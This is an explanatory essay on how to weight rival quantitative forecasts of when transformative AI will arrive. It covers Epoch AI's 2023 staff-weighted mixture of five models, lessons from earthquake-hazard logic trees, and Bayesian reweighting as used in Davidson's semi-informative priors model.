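# How to weight rival AI timeline models that have no predictive track record

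## What weights on timeline models mean and why no model has a track record

An AI timeline model is a quantitative model that outputs a probability distribution over the year in which some level of artificial intelligence arrives. That level is often transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an effect on the world at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. The models' estimates differ by decades, and in a few cases by centuries. Anyone who wants to combine them into one answer has to give each model a weight, a number between 0 and 1 that is the model's share of the combined answer.

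Inside-view models work out the date from the things that drive AI progress, such as computing power and better algorithms. Outside-view models start from base rates or long-run history and mostly ignore how AI works. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model takes the inside view: it estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, using quantities such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime, and projects when somebody could afford that much. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" model takes the outside view: it treats AI research as a long run of trials that have all failed so far, and derives from that run the chance that a coming trial succeeds. When Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reviewed both in 2023, it listed a median of 2052 for Cotra's model and a median somewhere after 2100 for Davidson's. (The median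 is the year by which a model gives the event a 50% chance.)

The simplest way to combine such models is a mixture, which averages their probabilities for each year according to the weights:

P(T by year y) = Σ wᵢ × Pᵢ(T by y)

Here T is the target event, Pᵢ is the probability from model i, wᵢ is that model's weight, and the weights sum to 1. Two invented models illustrate how much the result depends on the weights. Model A predicts AI fairly soon, and model B gives a low probability that it will come this century.

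| Year | Model A | Model B | Mixture, A weighted 0.8 | Mixture, A weighted 0.5 | Mixture, A weighted 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 4% | 8.8% | 7% | 6.4% |
| 2050 | 60% | 10% | 50% | 35% | 30% |
| 2075 | 85% | 15% | 71% | 50% | 43% |
| 2100 | 95% | 20% | 80% | 57.5% | 50% |

The median is 2050 with a weight of 0.8 on model A, 2075 with 0.5, and 2100 with 0.4, even though neither model has changed. The last reduction, of only 0.1, delays the median by 25 years. The mixture's cumulative probability rises slowly in the second half of the century, so lowering it slightly means it reaches 50% much later. The 2030 row hardly changes. Epoch AI warned of the same sensitivity in its own average of five models, whose weights its staff chose by judgment.

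### What the number stands for

A weight of 0.5 can mean quite different things, and the meaning decides what would count as a reason for it.

A model's weight may be the probability that its assumptions are right. Epoch AI uses this reading to justify its mixture, which multiplies the chance that each model's assumptions hold by the chance of TAI given those assumptions, then adds the products. This is the law of total probability, and it works only if exactly one set of assumptions is true. Real models fit that condition badly. Davidson's model describes what someone should expect if they know little beyond how long and how hard researchers have tried to build AI. It is hardly a rival theory of how people will build it, so it could be sound even if Cotra's compute estimates are also sound. Every model on the list could also be wrong, in which case the formula needs an extra term for that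 possibility.

Still, people can argue about a weight with this meaning before the outcome is known, by examining the assumptions. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) suggest doing this with a "counterfactual resiliency check", which means imagining that history had gone slightly differently in some respect the model ignores and asking whether the model would still have held. They found that Robin Hanson's model, which dates the next economic revolution from the spacing of earlier ones, conflicted with many plausible beliefs about how technology and societies develop. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, seemed to need little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe.

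A weight can also express, more loosely, how far one trusts a model compared with the others. Epoch AI told readers to treat its weights as a rough guide to "relative trustworthiness" rather than exact credences. Almost anything can be a reason for trust, including careful documentation or sensible parameters. But no rule converts trust into a number, so two people who agree about every strength and flaw of a model can give it weights of 0.3 and 0.6 without either being mistaken. Trust also gives no reason to average probabilities rather than odds, and Epoch AI found that its combined dates were even more sensitive to the method of averaging than to the weights.

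A working forecaster might instead define the right weights as those that minimise the mixture's error. This error can be measured as the squared gap between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over many forecasts. The weights that minimise it need not favour models with true assumptions. If one model always runs ten percentage points too high and another always runs ten points too low, both are flawed, but weighting them equally cancels their errors exactly. Justifying such weights requires a track record for each model, meaning a good number of its earlier predictions that somebody has checked against what happened.

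### Why the main predictions are still open

A timeline model gives a probability distribution for the date of a single event, so its main prediction will get only one check, while a weather service that issues a daily rain forecast gets 365 checks in a year.

Each passing year provides some evidence, but it tests only the early part of each model's distribution, where the models barely differ. All five models in Epoch AI's review put the probability of TAI by 2030 between 1% and 8%. Cotra's gave 8% and Davidson's 6%. Consider somebody who starts at even odds between these two models. If 2030 ends without TAI, which the models gave probabilities of 92% and 94%, Bayes' rule moves the odds to about 49.5 to 50.5. If TAI does arrive by then, the odds become roughly 57 to 43 in favor of Cotra's model. Even TAI's arrival would therefore shift the odds only slightly, although the two models' medians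 are at least nearly half a century apart.

The problem is worse because the models forecast different events. One model in the same review dates whole brain emulation, the running of a detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer. Another dates the next jump to a better mode of economic production. An event could settle one of these forecasts and leave the rest open. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main gaps.

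### Whether the claims of 2026 settle anything

All of this assumes that the event has not happened yet, but in 2026 several prominent people said it had. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. AGI is, roughly, AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that the field has no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of learning in unfamiliar environments, depending on the software connecting it to the test. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, warned against treating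 a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

The dispute is partly about what "AGI" means. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models. Joscha Bach, a researcher who adopted the term early, thinks today's systems still fall short because they need far too much data and computing power.

A bigger claim came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Two days later, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence, AI beyond human ability, was here. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk named no model and offered no specific evidence. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence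 Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports the reply from AI researcher Yann LeCun that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

Others who were impressed by the proof still placed superintelligence or AGI in the future. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence was arriving soon, according to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026). Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, which implies that he did not think it had already arrived. The same outlet reported that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished a series of independent technical checks by 27 November, and that the proof passed all the main ones. But even a correct proof would not resolve a model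 of TAI, because it is not an economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

Forecasters can agree in advance on how to settle such disputes. For *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, a question on the public forecasting platform Metaculus, either a direct demonstration or a confident and credible statement by the developers is enough. If people contest it, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote. This procedure would settle one question under one definition, but forecasters would still have to decide how to treat a model that predicts a different event.

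### What old predictions can and cannot supply

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since 1950, and some of those dates have passed. Armstrong and Sotala's paper is the best-known attempt to learn from these predictions. It uses a database of 257 predictions about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of these, 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year: the midpoint if the source gave a range, the year by which it gave a 50% chance if it stated one, or the median expert's answer if it reported a group.

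The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. Predictors did favor dates 16 to 25 years away, which made up 21 of 62 predictions by experts and 13 of 33 by non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise brought no visible benefit. This fits what psychologists know, which is that expertise develops where people get quick feedback, and AI forecasters get almost none.

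The comparison of experts with non-experts in Armstrong and Sotala (2012) has not held up. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column separating the two groups. The paper had instead used a column recording how each person reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the mistake and attributed it to a miscommunication about how he had coded the data. When Armstrong re-sorted the predictors by occupation, 54% of the predictions from AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% of those from other AI researchers, though he called the data incredibly sparse.

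The comparison with failed predictions has a different fault, which *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, explains. A prediction made in 2000 that AI would come by 2008 had failed by the time of the study, while one that said 2050 could not have failed yet. The failures are therefore mostly short predictions by construction, and their resemblance to the full set does not show that new predictions repeat old errors. AI Impacts also made a fairer, direct comparison and found that predictions from before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away. If the older methods were bad, this is weak evidence against the newer predictions, because a forecaster can reasonably expect the same remaining wait even as time passes.

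The sample has problems too. For its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results entered as single predictions, and repeat statements by the same person within ten years, then added some missing predictions, leaving 65 entries. Surveys tend to give dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people, so the dataset probably overrepresents people with something exciting to announce.

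The study's larger limitation for setting weights is that it mostly covers single dates based on people's judgment. A single-date prediction is wrong if the date passes without AI arriving, but a model that gave an 8% chance of arrival by 2030 would not be shown wrong by the same outcome. The study is a good reason to widen one's uncertainty, as Armstrong and Sotala recommend, but it contains no score for any distribution that would go into a mixture.

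### Records that belong to something else

A model's author may have a track record even when the model has none. Armstrong and Sotala allow that partial predictions about progress toward AI give some evidence that an expert knows the subject. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a 2014 follow-up by Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, uses the predictions in Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as one of its case studies. But such a record reflects the author's judgment, which can differ from the model. Two years after her report, Cotra published a personal median of 2040, while Epoch AI lists 2052 for the model. If TAI came in 2040, her revision would deserve more of the credit than the original distribution.

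The other candidate for a track record is the record of a model's inputs. Moore's law, for example, has an excellent one. But predicting AI from faster chips also requires assuming that AI will arrive once computers reach some level of power, without any new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala observe that predictors often leave this step out. Projections of the inputs can also be wrong. Epoch AI's staff gave the brain emulation model less weight partly because its compute projections had not come true.

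A newer input to timeline models is the time horizon, as measured by the evaluator METR. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. A forecaster can predict its growth correctly for years and still be wrong about how long a horizon an AI system needs to do the job in question. If two models extrapolate the same trend but assume different required horizons, an accurate forecast of the trend supports both equally and doesn't change their relative weights.

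## Epoch AI's 2023 review and weights from staff judgment

No timeline model has a predictive track record, so anyone who wants to combine models now has to base the weights on something else. The most direct source is the opinion of people who have read the models closely. Epoch AI weighted its five models this way in *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* (Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla, 2023). It also published every respondent's weights, so readers can work out how much the result depends on whose opinions are included.

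### How the staff set the weights

Eight staff members each judged how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be "essentially accurate". Epoch AI divided each person's answers by their total so that they summed to 1, then averaged the results across the team.

Besides Cotra's biological anchors and Davidson's semi-informative priors, the list had three other models. The insights-based model estimates what fraction of the discoveries needed for AI people have already made, and assumes that the rest will arrive at a steady rate, fitted to discoveries since 1945. The whole brain emulation model estimates when four requirements will all be met: enough computing power, a project that can pay for it, a good enough scan of a brain, and enough neuroscience to run the result. The phase transitions model, which builds on Hanson's work, uses the number of times the economy doubled between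 earlier jumps to a better mode of production to estimate how many doublings to expect before the next jump.

| Model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Average weight | Range of individual weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.83 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | 0.28 | 0.08 to 0.50 |
| Insights-based model | 4% | 8% | 15% | 0.03 | 0 to 0.15 |
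| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 0.03 | 0 to 0.07 |
| Phase transitions | 3% | 8% | 21% | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.29 |
| Published mixture | 8% | 27% | 54% | | |

The staff largely agreed that the emulation model deserved little weight. They disagreed widely about biological anchors, which Respondent 3 weighted at 0.83 and Respondent 5 at 0.14. Epoch AI described its team as split between people who weighted inside and outside views equally and people who preferred inside views. Respondent 5 fits neither description, because they gave the three outside-view models a combined weight of 0.79.

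### How far the weights move the answer

Multiplying each respondent's weights by the probabilities in the table gives the mixture that this person alone would have produced. (Two sets of weights sum to 0.99 and 1.01 because of rounding, and the figures below correct for that.)

| Respondent | Weight on biological anchors | TAI by 2050 | TAI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.83 | 41% | 69% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 38% | 65% |
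| 6 | 0.68 | 35% | 62% |
| 7 | 0.49 | 28% | 49% |
| 8 | 0.46 | 28% | 49% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 26% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 25% | 44% |
| 5 | 0.14 | 16% | 33% |

The probability of TAI by 2050 ranges from 16% to 41% depending on the weights, and nearly all of the difference comes from the weight on biological anchors. The three outside-view models all put the probability between 8% and 11%, so how a respondent divides the remaining weight among them hardly changes the result. Moving 0.1 of weight to biological anchors from the other four models adds roughly 3.6 percentage points. Removing the insights-based and emulation models would add less than one percentage point.

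The medians differ more. Respondent 3's mixture reaches 50% around 2066, assuming the probability rises linearly between 2050 and 2100. Respondent 5's reaches only 33% by 2100. On these figures, five of the eight respondents have a median after 2100, although two of those five are above 48% by then. The published median is 2089.

At the average weights, the table gives 29% by 2050, while the published figure is 27%. They differ because Epoch AI fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to the known points of each model and averaged the curves instead of the table's entries. For the same reason, the published 2030 figure is 8%, equal to the highest of the five models, while the entries average about 6%. Epoch AI warned that the curve-fitting has an important subjective component. The average weights also contain a small error. The individual weights on biological anchors average 0.52 rather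 than 0.50, and those on phase transitions 0.14 rather than 0.16, which changes the 2050 figure by less than a point. These discrepancies are small compared with the 25-point gap between Respondents 3 and 5.

The same eight people also weighted five forecasts based on human judgment rather than an explicit model: a survey of 738 machine learning researchers, the Metaculus forecast, a forecast by Samotsvety (a team of successful forecasters), Cotra's personal forecast, and one by the writer Holden Karnofsky. These forecasts give probabilities for 2050 between 40% and 63%, and the choice of respondent barely matters here. A plain weighted average using each person's weights falls between 54% and 59%, and the results for Respondents 3 and 5 differ by less than one percentage point.

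The median for these human forecasts is 2045, 44 years earlier than the median for the models. Epoch AI treats the models as something like a starting point, and the human forecasts as views that people reached after considering everything they knew. It published no figure that combines the two groups, so a reader who wants a single date has to decide how much weight each deserves. Switching from the models to the human forecasts raises the published probability for 2050 by 30 points, a bigger change than replacing Respondent 5 with Respondent 3 makes.

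### Whether the weights can be probabilities

Epoch AI's justification for its mixture holds only if exactly one model is right, so the models must be mutually exclusive (no two can be right together) and jointly exhaustive (at least one must be right).

Earthquake engineers have argued for years about these two conditions, exclusivity and exhaustiveness, because they also have to weight models that they cannot properly test. Their records often cover only a few centuries, while full validation would take thousands of years of data. They arrange the rival models in a "logic tree", have experts choose a weight for each branch, and average the results. Bommer and Scherbaum (2008) questioned whether the branches can meet either condition in practice. OpenQuake's *Logic-trees*, part of the manual for a program that calculates earthquake hazard, treats exclusivity as fairly easy to accept but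 exhaustiveness as harder, since it means assuming that the analyst already knows every option.

AI timeline models are not even mutually exclusive. One group could build transformative AI with machine learning and another could emulate a brain. Suppose that the biological anchors model correctly gives machine learning a 47% chance of success by 2050, that the emulation model correctly gives emulation a 25% chance, and that the two routes are independent. The chance that at least one has succeeded by 2050 is then 1 − (0.53 × 0.75), or about 60%. A mixture of the two models can never exceed 47%, whatever the weights. The routes are not really independent, since both need computing power, for instance, and this would lower the 60% figure. But it could not fall below 47%, because adding a second route cannot make success less likely.

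The staff's reasons for giving the emulation model a low weight mix up whether the model is accurate with whether brain emulation will come first. The failure of its computing projections is a reason to doubt the model. The staff also marked it down because current AI progress has so little to do with brain emulation. That is a reason to expect machine learning to produce TAI first, which could be true even if the emulation model were perfectly accurate. Epoch AI itself suggests reading this model as a latest date for TAI in case other methods fail or progress very slowly. Used that way, the model should be a backstop to the others, and it makes little sense to average it with them.

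The models are not exhaustive either, and normalising hides how likely a respondent thinks it is that all five are wrong. Respondent 5's weights are in the proportions 2:6:1:1:4. Raw answers of 20%, 60%, 10%, 10% and 40% would produce them, and so would 2%, 6%, 1%, 1% and 4%. The first set totals 140%, so a respondent who gave those answers must think that several models can be right at once, while one who gave the second set, which totals 14%, must think that all five are probably wrong. *The Quantification of Consistent Subjective Logic Tree Branch Weights for PSHA* (Runge and Scherbaum, 2012) warns earthquake analysts that scoring each model and then normalising can make a result look robust when it isn't.

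Putting the missing possibility back in is easy, but it requires a number that nobody has. If a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that all five models are wrong, the probability of TAI by 2050 becomes

0.8 × 29% + 0.2 × q

where q is the probability of TAI by 2050 if they are all wrong. With q at 0 the answer is 23%, and with q at 60% it is 35%. None of the five models says anything about q.

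Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, argues that models are never true, so a weight should be the probability that a model is better than the others on the list. Exactly one model must be the best, so these weights satisfy both conditions. But they no longer give a reason to average the models' forecasts. Cotra's 47% is the probability of TAI by 2050 if her assumptions hold. If her model is merely the best of five poor ones, the right probability could be very different. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) similarly states that averaging models by their probabilities suits the case where the true model is on the list.

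The weights can still be read more loosely as degrees of trust, a reading Epoch AI also gives. This reading is honest, but it makes 27% a summary of what eight people think of five models, and applying the laws of probability doesn't make it stronger evidence.

### What a reviewer can check without waiting

A reviewer can still have good reasons to trust a model before anyone knows when transformative AI will arrive. The reviewer can check whether the model's mechanism is plausible, whether its inputs are good, how much its forecast changes when doubtful inputs change, and whether it fits known facts.

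The insights-based model makes the questionable assumption that the rate of discovery is steady. If researchers found the easy insights first, the model is too optimistic, and if growing investment speeds up discovery, it is too pessimistic. The emulation model treats its ingredients as independent, although better brain scanning would surely help neuroscience. This probably makes its dates somewhat late, since ingredients that speed each other up tend to be complete sooner. The phase transitions model estimates when economic production will jump, but the user has to add an assumption about whether AI will cause that jump.

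The models' inputs also vary in quality. The emulation model uses very subjective distributions for when the ingredients will arrive, and its final dates are very sensitive to some of them. In Biological anchors, the model the staff trusted most, estimates of the computation needed run from 10^24 to 10^52 operations. Cotra weighted several anchors to get one distribution from this range, so the model with the largest weight has its own problem of choosing weights.

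Changing an assumption and rerunning a model shows which assumptions affect its result most. In the phase transitions model, choosing an exponential or a Pareto distribution for the waiting times changes the result a lot, because the Pareto distribution allows for far longer waits. The results from semi-informative priors depend on the assumed start date of AI research and on what counts as one attempt.

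These checks are useful for finding faults, and they help to explain why nobody gave the emulation model more than 0.07. They are much less useful for choosing between biological anchors and semi-informative priors, the choice that produced the spread from 16% to 41%. Biological anchors uses a lot of information about what drives AI progress, so many of its parts could be wrong, while semi-informative priors uses so little that there is less to get wrong but also less to learn from it. Respondents 3 and 5 could therefore agree on every fault in both models and still disagree about which kind of model to trust.

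Earthquake scientists can sometimes rely more on data when they weight their models. Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, describes how the makers of a new Italian hazard model weighted eleven earthquake models. They first rejected any model that was incompatible with the catalogue of past earthquakes or that independent experts found physically implausible. They then multiplied each surviving model's score in tests by its score from a panel of experts, and normalised the products. A timeline model has no test score, so its weight would depend entirely on the expert score.

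### Eight colleagues and their prior views

Averaging eight people's opinions cancels out errors only if they make different ones, and colleagues at one organisation read the same reports and talk to each other. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests without giving data that few people who quote a timeline have worked it out themselves, and that everything people know about timelines may trace back to about ten individuals. Anyone who treats those repeated opinions as independent will be overconfident. However, the range from 0.14 to 0.83 suggests that Epoch AI's staff did not simply copy each other's weights.

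A shared outlook could still have affected which models the staff considered, and leaving a model off the list gives it a weight of zero. Epoch AI left out David Roodman's influential *Modelling the Human Trajectory*, for example, because it has no explicit forecast. The length of the list also affects the weights. Runge and Scherbaum describe a known bias in which people start from equal weights and adjust from there, so each model gets less weight as the list grows. With two inside-view and three outside-view models, the outside view starts at 0.6. Adding two more inside-view models based on computing power would lower that to 0.43 without any new evidence about AI.

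American guidance on earthquake hazard from 1997 addresses the problem of a narrow panel. According to Zanetti, it separates the role of proposing a model from that of evaluating one, and makes a separate person or team responsible for the final weights. The experts need not agree on which model is right, but they should agree that the combined distribution represents them as a group or, as a weaker requirement, the wider scientific community. Epoch AI claimed only to report its own team's view, but a timelines panel that claimed to represent the wider community would need to include people who doubt the whole approach of forecasting AI from computing power.

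A more worrying possibility is that reviewers trust whichever model gives the date they already believed, in which case the mixture would only restate their own opinion. Scientists seem prone to this kind of bias. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, ran an experiment with advanced science students and surveyed practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Both groups rated research reports higher in quality when the reports agreed with their prior beliefs, and in the student experiment stronger beliefs made the effect larger. Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, asked 94 people to predict a study's outcome before reading about it. Those whose belief the study confirmed rated its methodology more positively.

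Giving a model less weight because its result is surprising can be reasonable, since a result that contradicts good evidence is more likely to contain a mistake. But a reviewer who lowers a model's weight because of the date it forecasts has already used that evidence, so combining the weighted mixture of models with the same evidence afterwards would count it twice.

The published weights allow a rough test of whether this happened. Epoch AI noticed that people who trusted biological anchors tended to trust Cotra's personal forecast too. The correlation is about 0.6, but it drops to about 0.3 without Respondent 3. The correlation also has an innocent explanation, because Cotra derived her personal forecast from the same model.

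The later human forecasts make a better test. The survey of researchers and Karnofsky's forecast have medians of 2059 and 2060, while the other three fall between 2039 and 2043. Respondent 5 gave the two later forecasts a total weight of 0.14, and Respondent 3 gave them 0.12. Respondent 5 should have favored them if biological anchors had seemed untrustworthy because its date was too early. Across all eight people, the weight on biological anchors has almost no correlation with the weight on the later forecasts. This counts against the simplest version of the worry, but eight people is a very small sample, and the human forecasts differ in more than their dates. Asking each reviewer for their own date before they saw the models would have tested the worry properly.

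### What publishing the weights achieves

The best reply to these objections is that readers don't have to accept the average. Epoch AI published the individual weights and its code, and the web page lets readers enter their own weights. A reader who thinks the staff gave the inside view too much weight can enter Respondent 5's weights and get 16%. Using equal weights instead of the staff's would still involve judgment. It would give about 20% by 2050 on the same table, but it would mean trusting the insights-based model as much as biological anchors, which none of the eight respondents did.

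Being able to change the weights does not correct the list of models or give the probability that all five are wrong. It also doesn't show that anyone can have a weight as exact as 0.28 in mind. Zanetti considers three defences of precise weights in earthquake work. The weights might be the experts' own estimates of their uncertainty, but the evidence may be too thin to support such exact estimates. They might be a convenient way to record a vague judgment, but then whoever converts "fairly likely" into a number influences the result. Zanetti finds it more promising to admit that the judgments are imprecise and report that imprecision with the result.

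The review would then report a range of 16% to 41% by 2050 next to the average. That range covers only the disagreement among eight colleagues. A reader who put all the weight on one model could get between 8% and 47%, depending on the model.

A range also avoids a misunderstanding that an average can cause. In the Italian project, the two models that the experts rated highest estimated about 4.75 and 6.1 magnitude 4.5 earthquakes a year. Zanetti points out that a panel split between those estimates need not believe in a number halfway between them. Similarly, the published median is 2089, but none of the five models has a median between 2064 and 2100. If the weights are right, the mixture still gives the right odds for a bet on TAI by 2089, but it would be a mistake to read 2089 as the year the staff thought most likely.

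Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, published his own weights for "anchors", meaning things that can guide people's expectations of future machine learning systems. *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (Steinhardt, 2022) is part of a series about them. He later gave current machine learning a weight of 4, complex systems 3 and thought experiments 2, while six others, including evolution, the economy and humans, shared 1.7. These anchors don't produce dates, and he noted that the right weights depend on the question, so nobody can calculate the effect of choosing different weights.

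Steinhardt gave current machine learning twice the weight of thought experiments, but thought the reverse was just as defensible. He did not think the same of a 5 to 1 ratio in either direction, and he invited anyone who held such a view to write up the case for it. In Epoch AI's review, Respondent 3 preferred biological anchors to semi-informative priors by about 10 to 1, while Respondent 5 preferred semi-informative priors by about 3 to 1. Epoch AI published comments on the general pattern of the weights but did not publish either respondent's reasons.

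## Davidson's semi-informative priors and the limits of Bayesian model averaging

Epoch AI's staff chose their weights by judgment and had no rule for changing them when new evidence came in. Bayesian statistics supplies such a rule. Bayesian model averaging takes the weight each model had before the data, multiplies it by the probability that the model gave to the data, and rescales the products so that they sum to 1:

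P(Mᵢ | D) = P(D | Mᵢ) × P(Mᵢ) / Σⱼ P(D | Mⱼ) × P(Mⱼ)

Here Mᵢ is model i, D is the data, P(Mᵢ) is the model's prior weight and P(Mᵢ | D) is its new weight. Most models contain parameters whose true values nobody knows, so P(D | Mᵢ) has to be an average. The analyst works out the probability of the data for every possible value θ of the parameters, and counts each value according to how probable the model made it beforehand:

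P(D | Mᵢ) = ∫ P(D | θ, Mᵢ) × P(θ | Mᵢ) dθ

Statisticians call this average the marginal likelihood. The prior weights still come from judgment, but two people with different priors multiply them by the same likelihoods, so enough informative data will bring their weights close together.

### Reweighting by years without AGI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used this rule inside a single timeline model. He worked out what someone should expect if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and had learned each year only how much effort and computing power had gone into AI research and that nobody had yet built AGI. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

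In the simplest version, each calendar year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The "first-trial probability" is the chance of success in the first year. If it is 1/N, then after n failed years the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n). A first-trial probability of 1/10 would fall to 1/20 after ten failed years and 1/80 after seventy.

The first-trial probability affects the result more than any other input, and Davidson had only weak evidence for it. He favored a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, based on several reference classes. One was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and his 11 examples of these took a median of 75 years. Because he was unsure, he gave weight to several update rules with different inputs, then reweighted them by the probability each had assigned to the failure so far.

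Consider two rules with equal prior weights, one starting at 1/10 and the other at 1/1000. The years from 1956 to 2025 make 70 failed trials. Under the 1/10 rule, the probability of 70 failures in a row is

9/10 × 10/11 × … × 78/79 = 9/79

because every numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. The same product for the 1/1000 rule is 999/1069.

| First-trial probability | Prior weight | Probability of 70 failures | New weight | Chance of AGI in the next 10 years |
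|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.50 | 9/79 = 0.114 | 0.11 | 11.2% |
| 1/1000 | 0.50 | 999/1069 = 0.935 | 0.89 | 0.9% |

In this case, updating the weights lowers the mixture's probability of AGI in the next ten years from 6.1% to 2.0%, a factor of three.

The figure 9/79 is a marginal likelihood. The 1/10 rule uses a probability distribution over the yearly chance p, with density 9(1 − p)⁸ and mean 1/10, rather than fixing p at exactly 10%. The probability of 70 failures at a given p is (1 − p)⁷⁰, and averaging this over the distribution gives 9/79.

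Davidson argues that anyone who puts weight on several rules has to update the weights, because keeping them fixed produces inconsistent predictions. Someone who held equal weights in 1956 could have calculated then that their estimate after 70 years without AGI would be 2.0%. If they instead said 6.1% after those 70 years, they would be abandoning their original view without any new reason.

In Davidson's example with 64 failed years, equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000 become 39% and 61%, and the probability of AGI by 2036 drops only from 5.2% to 4.4%. The update therefore makes little difference within the range he finds plausible. It has more effect on rules that made early success likely. He also gave some weight to the hypothesis that AGI is impossible, under which failure is certain every year. If that hypothesis starts at 20% and the remaining weight is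 on a 1/300 rule, it reaches 23% by 2020, compared with 67% if the remaining weight is on a 1/10 rule.

Bayesian model averaging works here because all the rules start in 1956, describe the same event and assign a probability to every year of the record, but it leaves a lot to judgment. Davidson's central estimate gives initial weights of 30% each to rules that count trials by calendar years, by researcher-years and by computing power, and 10% to AGI being impossible. He says he set these weights by intuition. The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, but other inputs he considers plausible give anything from 1% to 18%. When he assumed no AGI by 2025, the central figure dropped to 4.6%, partly because fewer years remained before 2036.

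### The same update on Epoch AI's five models

The rule applies just as easily to the average weights from Epoch AI.

| Model | Weight now | If no TAI by 2030 | If TAI by 2030 | If no TAI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Insights-based model | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 0.03 | under 0.01 | 0.03 |
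| Phase transitions | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

If 2030 ends without TAI, biological anchors loses only 0.01 of its weight. The chance of TAI between 2031 and 2050 would then be 24.4% with the old weights and 24.1% with the new ones. If TAI does arrive by 2030, the weight on biological anchors rises to 0.63, but too late to help forecast when TAI will arrive.

The update is so small because all five models give nearly the same probability to no TAI by 2030, whereas Davidson's 1/10 and 1/1000 rules assigned probabilities of 11% and 93% to the 70 failures. More years without TAI would separate the models only slowly. After 20 more such years, biological anchors would still have the largest weight of the five, even though it gave TAI a 47% chance of arriving by then.

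### Finding data that every model predicts

Richer data than a yearly yes or no could separate the models faster. Cotra's model includes projections of hardware prices and of spending on training runs, which people can already check. But the formula requires the probability of the same data under every model, and the other models mostly don't include one. Davidson deliberately left out information about the achievements and methods of AI research, including estimates of how much computation AGI needs. He takes the growth of computing power as an input from elsewhere, so his model doesn't assign it a probability.

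Filling the gap with a convenient number distorts the weights. Suppose Cotra's model had given a 30% chance to the narrow range that turned out to contain actual spending on computing power. If the analyst enters a probability of 1 for Davidson's model because it takes spending as given, the weight on Cotra's model relative to Davidson's falls from 0.64 to 0.35. Cotra's model would lose weight to a model that made no prediction, even though its own forecast was good. Entering 30% for both models leaves the weights unchanged. An analyst could also attach a separate spending forecast to Davidson's model and score that, but the score would measure only the added forecast, which could be attached to any other model just as well.

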